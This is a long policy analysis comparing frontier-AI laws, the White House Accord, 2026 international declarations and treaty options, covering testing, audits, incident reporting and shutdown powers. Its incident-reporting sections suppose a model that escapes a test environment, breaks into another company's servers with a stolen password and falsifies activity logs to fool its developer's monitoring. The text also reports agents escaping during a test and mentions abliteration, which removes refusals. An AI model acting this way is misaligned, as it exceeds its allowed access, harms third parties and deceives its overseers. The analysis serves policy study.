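The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, names four risks. Three resemble those on the American list: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. The Code adds harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding, and a developer that does not sign must show the Commission how else it meets them. Meta refused to sign when the Code appeared, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

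American developers publish their frameworks on their websites, while signatories of the Code send theirs to the AI Office with a report on each model. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risk. EU officials can therefore see material that a company would be reluctant to make public, but outside researchers learn less.

Despite these differences, companies can reuse much of their compliance work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports as common obligations in California, New York and parts of the AI Act. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a single Frontier Governance Framework that it designed to fit all three state laws.

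### Testing and the power to stop a release

No American state requires a frontier developer to run a particular test, let alone pass one. A developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model. If the company writes in its framework that it will test whether every model can help someone make biological weapons, it has to run those tests, but it could have promised less.

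The AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Signatories of the Code also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

In the United States, federal reviews of frontier models before release are voluntary. President Trump ordered them in June 2026, apparently in response to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. Officials finished the framework for the reviews by 1 August but would not say whether they planned to publish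 it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that if the framework stayed unpublished, companies that were not at the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

The AI Act also contains the clearest power to take a model off the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. South Korea's science minister has a narrower power to order a company to stop or correct a breach of the law.

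California and New York have both considered stronger rules and dropped them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control. In its analysis of a 2025 draft of the state's present act, the State Assembly stressed that the draft required developers only to disclose whether they had that ability. New York's legislature voted to forbid large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment replaced the article containing that ban with transparency duties.

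From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials cannot use it to hold back a model that they think is dangerous.

### Audits and protection for employees

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an external audit. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted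 copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, including whether it followed its own safety framework, but does not have to test the model. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, independent evaluators examine the model, but no outside auditor checks the company's compliance each year.

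TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, Schweikert reported. TechNet has a point about some of the work. An auditor can easily check whether a company published its framework on time, but would need judgement to decide whether the company properly applied a safeguard that the framework describes in general terms. That is a reason to write standards before 2028, and the delayed start leaves time to do so.

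The Illinois bill passed easily even though it required audits. The Senate vote was 52 to 5 and the House vote was 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. A draft of California's act also required yearly audits, with a delay to let the new auditing industry grow, but the final act left them out.

Employees can report problems that an auditor misses. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents if they warn an authority or a superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act extends some protection to other employees who report breaches in good faith. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every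 quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it.

California also protects whistleblowers. Mondaq describes New York the same way, but no section of the RAISE Act covers whistleblowers, so employees there rely mainly on general employment law. According to Tam, Connecticut has a narrower law focused on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

### The White House Accord and its milestones

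President Trump called the single-page Accord "morally binding", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Although nobody can enforce it, it includes some measures that most of the statutes lack. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
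2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal and external reviewers.

Suppose monitoring software fails to detect an agent opening connections outside its test environment. The internal team should discover the failure and repair the software. The external auditor should check whether the repair works, and the board committee should hear from both and press the company if the repair doesn't work.

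The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies developed notable models in 2025, so the Accord does not cover the whole industry even in the United States.

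Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and set dates for putting the Accord into practice. CNA reported these milestones:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

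If the companies keep to these dates, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the auditors could start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. The Accord does not name a common auditor or test method, so six auditors could each work differently. Unlike Illinois, it does not forbid a financial interest between a company and its auditor, and its milestones do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

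The Accord's signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If Congress did so, Illinois's detailed rules on auditors would be an obvious source for what the Accord leaves out.

### When a model under test breaks into another company's system

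In practice, the laws differ most after something goes wrong. Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in a closed environment. The model finds a way out, enters another company's servers with a stolen password and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $200,000. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, when all three state laws are in effect, the developer's staff work out what happened.

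The developer probably does not have to report this to any of the three states. Their laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

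The break-in involved no injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It also involved no deception of the developer.

Now suppose the model sent false activity logs to the developer's monitoring software to hide its escape. The developer would probably have to report this if the deception showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. There is an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one was designed to test hacking skills. The company's lawyers could still debate whether the risk had risen enough and whether the exception applied, and the reporting deadline would arrive before they finished.

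| Regime | Whom the developer tells | Deadline for the first report | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach: 6 March | The developer sends updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days: 16 March | The office may share the report with the legislature and governor, and includes such incidents in a summary report |
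| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on 4 March | The office reviews the report and may pass it to other public bodies; yearly summaries begin in 2028 |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on 4 March | Both review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government; yearly summaries begin by 2029 |
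| South Korea | The science minister receives the results of risk management, but the safety provisions require no separate incident report | None | The minister can investigate a suspected breach of the law and order the company to correct it |
| Japan | Nobody | None | The government can study the case and give advice |
| White House Accord | Nobody outside the company except its auditor | None | The internal team fixes the problem and the board committee receives a report |

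The European duty is broader in that a serious cyberattack can count even if the model deceived nobody. But it is less certain to apply here, because the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market and this model is unreleased. The Code's signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, which supports reporting, but a developer could dispute that the law requires it.

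The deadlines also start at different moments. California's act, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain. New York uses the same test but also allows 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident occurred, and its law does not make clear which starting point applies if the two fall on different days.

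All three states set a much shorter deadline if lives are in danger. If the stolen password also gave the model control of a hospital's ventilators, the developer would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The public would learn little about an incident at first. CalMatters (2025) reported that California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and that companies' trade secrets may be missing even from the versions legislators see. New York and Illinois also keep the reports out of public records, and their yearly summaries combine incidents without naming the companies. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to be frank, but other developers may wait a year or more to learn something they could use immediately.

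If a developer's model hacks a company, the reporting duties in New York and Illinois do not require the developer to tell that company, although other laws might. The hacked company could report the break-in, since both states accept reports from the public, but officials must review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. Officials could also learn of a break-in, even one that involved no deception, from the summaries that large developers must regularly send both states, by default every three months. These summaries cover the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

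The Accord describes the behaviour in the example more directly than the other texts do, since it calls for companies to stop their models from entering systems in unintended ways. However, it does not designate anyone in government for companies to notify when this happens. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that the administration's task force is due to recommend improvements to how companies report breaches and hacks to federal authorities. The task force has 120 days, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

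### Where the texts agree and where they divide

The three state laws and the EU's Code already set similar duties for large frontier developers: a written safety framework, an assessment of severe risks and a report on each new model. Governments could put these duties into a common agreement without inventing much. South Korea's duty to assess and manage risks would fit too, although its act does not require a public framework. Japan would have to add almost all of these duties.

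Incident reporting rules share a principle but differ in detail. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Governments could settle that difference by choosing a number. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder but more useful, since even a one-hour deadline would not produce a report of a break-in that falls outside the definition. Compute thresholds also affect what the rules cover. A common threshold of 10^25 operations would bring more companies under the American rules, while 10^26 would release some models from the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

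The Illinois and New York acts can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, which avoids duplicate incident reports. In Illinois, the federal rule must include equivalent external audits. Neither act extends this to foreign law, but a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let developers comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

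The laws and pledges differ on external audits, but perhaps not for long, since Illinois requires them and six of the largest American companies have accepted the idea in the Accord. They differ more deeply on compulsory testing and the power to stop a release. The EU has both, while California and New York rejected stronger controls before settling on disclosure. A common rule on frameworks, model reports and incidents would mostly extend what large developers already do, but American legislators have so far left the power to withdraw a dangerous model out of every frontier law they have passed, and would have to accept it for a common rule to include it.

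## The declarations of 2026 and what their signatories promised

The four main texts that governments issued or proposed in the autumn of 2026 deal with testing, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms and a possible international body. They are not legally binding, and none would give anyone the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

A signatory that breaks a declaration risks only its reputation, so the choice of verb matters. If a company commits to publish its test results, anyone can check whether it did, but a company that only "recognises the importance" of publishing them can publish nothing without breaking its word. A government that promises to "explore" an idea can keep that promise by holding one meeting about it and then dropping it.

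| Text | Date | Who stands behind it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders and ministers of 20 states, and the president of the European Commission | At launch: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and all companies |
| G7 chair's statement | 20 October 2026 | France, as chair of the meeting | Members do not sign a chair's statement |
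| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | The United States, China, Germany, Google and Meta, among others |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed on 30 November 2026 for the G20 summit of 27 and 28 November 2027 | The British government | Nobody has signed, because governments have not agreed a text |

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

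Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call at the United Nations in New York. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories, who represent 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so either another state had joined or the count includes Finland twice. Eight of the 20 states are EU members, including Germany and Spain. The others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

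The leaders promise nothing on their own behalf. They "call for" action from three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
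- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

This is the strongest demand on testing in any of the four texts. But the leaders address it to companies, and only legislators can make a test mandatory for every company. The leaders do not say they will pass such a law. Canada would have to write one, while the eight EU members already have the AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models.

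The proposal for an institution is vaguer. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The phrase "enable verification" is less specific than that comparison. It could mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing a method for states to use themselves.

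If governments agreed on a threshold, such as the ability to break into a power station's control system without human help, and an evaluator found that a new model had reached it, the institution would call a meeting. The leaders do not say who would confirm the finding, whether the developer would have to hold the model back in the meantime, or what the meeting could decide.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and urged member states to explore such an institution, in almost the same words as the leaders (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). His support gives the idea a route into the UN's own talks. A larger problem is that the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, did not sign. Britain did not sign either, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a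 global agreement himself.

The leaders' concern about unequal access may help explain why Kenya and South Africa joined. Neither has a leading developer, so they cannot press a domestic company for pre-release access. A promise of trusted evaluation for all regions would cover them, unlike the testing agreements between a few rich countries and American firms.

Some critics thought the approach too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he said, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against hacking, and hold developers liable. He thought the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions,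 would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

Spielkamp is right that the EU does not need to wait, since the Commission gained the power in August to order a model off the market. But that power covers only the European market. Laws against hacking apply after somebody has broken into a system and do not require a developer to test a model beforehand. Enforcing existing law would therefore achieve part of what the Call's signatories want, and sooner, but it would not produce common standards in countries that have no such law.

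### The G7 chair's statement of October

The G7's digital ministers met online a month later, with France in the chair, to follow up their leaders' summit in Evian. All seven members, including the United States, took part, along with the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Afterwards France issued a chair's statement, which is the chair's own account of the discussion. Other governments don't sign such a statement and may not agree with all of it.

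*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a detailed report on the Japanese government's provisional translation of the chair's statement, shows how carefully France chose its verbs. The ministers "discussed" measures that developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, and "were able to consider" several ways to coordinate better. France was firmest in stating that the members need a coordinated and convergent approach to identifying risks and sharing incident reports, but it did not specify who will share what, or by when.

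One of the options was a dedicated high-level group, which would link the four parts of the G7 that already deal with AI security. They might need linking if, for example, a model under test found a flaw in software that banks use for payments. National cybersecurity agencies would take this up in their own working group, but finance ministries and central banks have a separate group of cyber experts, and diplomats have the Ise-Shima Cyber Group. Digital ministries, which probably know the developer best, meet in a fourth. A high-level group could bring all of them together while the flaw was still secret.

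The ministers did not decide to create the proposed body. They also left open who would sit on it and whether developers would have to give it any information. France expected developers and independent experts to cooperate voluntarily.

For most of the work, France pointed to existing bodies, including the international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, several standards organisations and the Hiroshima reporting framework. 春夏冬 observes that this suits Japan. Japan launched the Hiroshima process in 2023 and can bring it ready-made to any G7 arrangement, but it would have to compete for influence over the design of a new institution. Five of the seven G7 states had not joined the Call for Control at its launch, so it is not surprising that their ministers showed less interest in a new body than the Call's signatories did.

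This is formally the weakest of the three texts issued so far. Its main value is that American officials took part in a meeting whose chair named loss of control as a risk of frontier models, alongside cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A later agreement could start from that list without reopening the debate about which risks to include.

### Who signed the Paris Call

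On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Leaders from eight other countries took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the Paris Declaration. The EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, even though it has the most developed law on the subject.

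The list of signatories grew almost immediately. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. On 10 November, the Government of the Netherlands published a list of nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The list then included every country whose leader had attended. The United States had also attended but was not on the list, although it signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains later in November.

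France, Japan and Britain had not signed the Call for Control at its launch, so Paris added three G7 governments to those that had signed a text. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore had signed the Call in September but are not on the Dutch list.

The Dutch list names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and neither government explains the difference. Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia did not sign in Paris, but all four had accepted external auditors in the White House Accord, so their absence does not mean that they reject all outside checks. Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington.

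In the French and Dutch versions, the participants want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version leaves out verification, meaning checks on whether a party is keeping its promises. The omission changes little in practice, because the word does not appear in the commitments that follow.

### What the Paris signatories committed to

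The Paris Call contains three commitments: a common framework for evaluation, responsibility according to each party's role, and information sharing. Each mixes firm and loose wording.

| Subject | Firmer wording | Looser wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | All are "committed to establishing" a common framework and "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings | All "recognize the role" of existing testing networks; a list of what a shared repository "could encompass" |
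| Responsibility: everyone | All "commit to ensure strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | "Clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety |
| Responsibility: governments | None | They "recognize the need" for clear law on large-scale damage |
| Responsibility: developers | They "commit to disclose" capabilities and risks, and "commit to implement" shutdown mechanisms | They support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and "acknowledge the risk" of people removing safeguards |
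| Information sharing | Governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers | All "recognize the value" of aligning incident reports and of "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help |

The evaluation framework is to cover misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as well as loss of control. The promise to publish findings in a standard format may be its most useful part, because developers' test results are hard to compare. Suppose two companies each report that their model solved 30 of 50 hacking tasks. If one model had a single attempt at each task and the other had ten, the first is more capable. Under a standard format, both companies would have to state the number of attempts.

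Nobody has said who will write that format or when. The signatories also did not settle who decides whether a finding is "non-sensitive". Alarming results are the easiest for a company to call sensitive, for instance a finding that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Sometimes the company would be right, because publishing the details could help an attacker. But without an outside body to review these decisions, the public repository could end up containing mainly reassuring results.

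Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Her government seems to understand a common framework as shared testing methods more than identical duties for companies.

"Strict compliance" is the firmest phrase in the text, but its effect varies by country. In France, Finland and the Netherlands the AI Act already applies, so a company there promises to obey the law. Canada has no rules for frontier developers yet, so the promise requires nothing under Canadian standards until Ottawa sets or recognises some.

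Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluators is much more qualified. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to keep outside evaluators away from unreleased models can continue to do so. City AM reported that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. That refusal would probably not have broken this promise.

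The signatories were firmer about shutdown. Developers commit to being able to stop any model operations "within their control", even while a model is in training or only their own staff are using it. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required this capability by law. Covering internal use is sensible, since the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July escaped during a test. A developer that notices an escape needs to be able to stop every copy of the model it is running, not just the service it sells to customers.

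The words "within their control" limit the promise. A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights somebody has downloaded, and several of the Paris signatories publish weights. Nor can it switch off an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers. The signatories also do not say when a company must use its mechanism, so a company could build one, never use it and still keep its promise. They do not specify how quickly the mechanism must work or whether anyone outside the company will test it.

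The developers only "acknowledge" a risk from open weights. The text mentions abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The developers recognise the importance of dealing with this while preserving the benefits of open models for research and safety, but they do not promise to withhold the weights of a model that is too dangerous to publish.

The governments also avoid committing themselves in their clause on damage across borders. They "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If criminals in one country used a French company's model to shut down hospitals in Norway, the hospitals would want to know whether they could claim from the developer, in which country's courts, and what they would have to prove. The governments agree that the law should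 settle such questions but do not suggest any answers.

The signatories say they want clarity about liability in order to protect the people harmed and give companies legal certainty. The clause is compatible with a rule that developers always pay and with a rule that they pay up to a fixed limit. Either rule would achieve both aims, but companies would much prefer the limit, under which victims such as hospitals might not recover their losses.

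The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and want timely reports of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as well as of warning signs before any harm occurs. Such incidents would include a model breaking out of a test and into another company's servers, which the three American state laws would often miss. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning their reporting arrangements and of exploring whether any new mechanism would help, and no developer has agreed to report anything by a deadline.

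The promise to whistleblowers is more concrete. Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check in a year whether Canada or Japan has opened one. These channels could also partly make up for weak incident reporting, because an employee could tell the authorities about an escape that the company had chosen not to report.

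### Whether the Paris Call needs enforcement

The announcement included no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The agreement also sets no shared limits on risk, so two signatories could find the same dangerous ability in their models, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking the agreement.

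Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content. He told Global News that "this is what we need" but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". Canada illustrates the difficulty. It has relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies and recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed alongside it. If the government later sets standards for Cohere, it will be supervising a company in which it has a large financial stake.

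The best defence of the Paris Call is that it builds on frameworks that have enforcement, so it does not need its own. The signatories chose to use existing networks for evaluation, existing arrangements for incidents, and national authorities for oversight. New arrangements could take years to negotiate and might duplicate the work of the EU's AI Office. On this view, the declaration helps bring national systems closer together, and national law provides the penalties.

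Building on existing frameworks works for the EU members that signed but poorly for the rest. Britain and Canada have no regulator with powers over frontier models, so they would have to rely on companies' goodwill. Martin-Bariteau's point about the past is also mostly fair. Companies did publish safety frameworks after Seoul, but most of those that had promised the British institute pre-release access were slow to provide it. The promise to publish was more successful, and outsiders could see when a framework was missing. By that test, the Paris promises most likely to last are those on published findings and whistleblower channels, while outsiders can check almost nothing about a promise to support evaluators "as appropriate".

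Voluntary promises can also become law later. California did this with the Seoul promise on safety frameworks, and a legislature could do the same with shutdown mechanisms. It would need to add what the Paris signatories left out, most importantly a test that the mechanism works and a rule about when to use it.

### The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles

Burnham took part in the Paris meeting and then set out his own plan three weeks later. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that he wants in a Manchester Compact:

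- People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to spot problems and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for instance in science and medicine.

These four items are topics for negotiation. Burnham has not published a draft that commits governments to anything, so there are no signatories yet and no wording of commitments to compare. The list does not specify which companies it would cover, whom they would report incidents to, or whether governments would have to change their laws. The fourth item differs from the others because a country could meet it by using AI in hospitals, without requiring anything of frontier developers.

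The AI Security Institute is expected to fill in some of the detail by publishing proposed technical standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If it does, these may matter sooner than the Compact, because the Paris signatories promised common evaluation standards without saying who would write them. The British institute could offer its draft to those signatories without waiting for the G20. Burnham has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

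Support for compulsory testing before release has weakened over the four texts. In September the Call's signatories wanted it. In October the G7 ministers discussed steps that developers could take before release, and in November the Paris signatories tied evaluation to what was "appropriate" or to national standards. Burnham's safeguard is closer to an external audit, since independent experts would assess how a company manages risk but would not necessarily test the model. He has also offered the institute's help with testing.

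The later texts are probably weaker partly because they involve more of the states that have developers to protect. France, Britain and Japan joined in Paris, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the texts did not weaken in every respect, since the Call has nothing on shutdown mechanisms or whistleblowers and no company had signed it. Britain will find it hard to keep commitments on these subjects in a text that the United States and China would also have to accept.

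The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are further from law than any of these. King Charles III had gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between the United States and Europe, then coordinated the drafting. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the launch, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. One of the ten principles calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Another would keep people responsible for decisions to kill, to convict or to deny someone medical care or liberty. According to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), the drafters did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation. They therefore left out any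 deadline, regulator or duty to report. Google and Nvidia, which had stayed out of the Paris Call, were able to support the principles.

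## Legal forms a binding agreement could take

None of the declarations of 2026 legally binds developers. Governments that want a binding rule could sign a treaty or agree to accept each other's tests. They could also have an international body certify states and restrict trade with those that fail, or write a shared technical standard for each country's law to cite. To compare these forms, suppose that several allied governments want to require every developer to have each frontier model tested before release by a body the developer does not control.

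### A treaty: the Council of Europe's convention on AI

A treaty is a slow way to impose duties on companies. Governments negotiate and sign a text, but a signature does not fully bind them. Each government then seeks approval at home, which in the United States requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. With that approval, it can ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Even then, most states have to pass or amend a law before a company has a new duty.

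The closest precedent is the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council's experts finished the groundwork in December 2021. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it.

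The Convention obliges states to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city uses AI to decide who receives housing benefit, for example, the state must deal with the risk that the system discriminates. The text has no compute threshold and no duties specifically for frontier developers. It also lets each state decide much of how to comply. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a state may rely on existing laws, and even "non-legally binding measures" can count as carrying out the Convention.

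The Convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. States must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the Convention's duties to them or by taking other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025). Norway will apply the duties to private companies and the EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). A developer could therefore have different duties in Norway and Ukraine under the same treaty.

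States do not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a blanket exemption that applies regardless of what kind of organisation carries out the activity. A private company that builds a hacking model for an intelligence agency would probably fall outside the Convention, although such a model may need testing more than most.

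The exclusion of research is a bigger problem for the evaluation rule. According to the Commission's proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model awaiting release is often such a system. Governments could argue that tests of a dangerous model fall under the exception, but a new treaty or a protocol (an addition to a treaty that states ratify separately) would give them a stronger legal basis.

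The Convention is not in force. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. No EU country has signed separately, so those three would most likely come from signatories such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland. The Convention would enter into force about three months after meeting this requirement. For example, if four more signatories, including three Council of Europe members, had ratified on 10 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

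Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests why governments have been slow to ratify. Ratifying can require a parliamentary vote, talks between ministries and new domestic rules. Once the Convention is in force, a conference of its members will also interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. The conference will not be a court and cannot impose sanctions, but it could gradually create expectations that governments would rather avoid. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but for now mostly lets states express support. Signing still obliges a state not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

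The delay is not unusual. An earlier Council of Europe treaty, on personal data, opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1985. But developers release new frontier models several times a year, and California's frontier AI law took effect three months after the governor signed it.

### A draft treaty that would halt development

A treaty can be much more precise than the Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, published a full draft with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until someone knows how to do it safely.

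The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The draft sorts training runs by size, and its limits are far below those in existing laws:

| Operations used in training | Draft treaty | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 | No restriction | Below the threshold for systemic risk | Not covered |
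| 5 × 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Below the threshold for systemic risk | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Below the threshold for systemic risk | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Evaluation required | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^26 | Prohibited | Evaluation required | Transparency report; safety framework if the developer is large |

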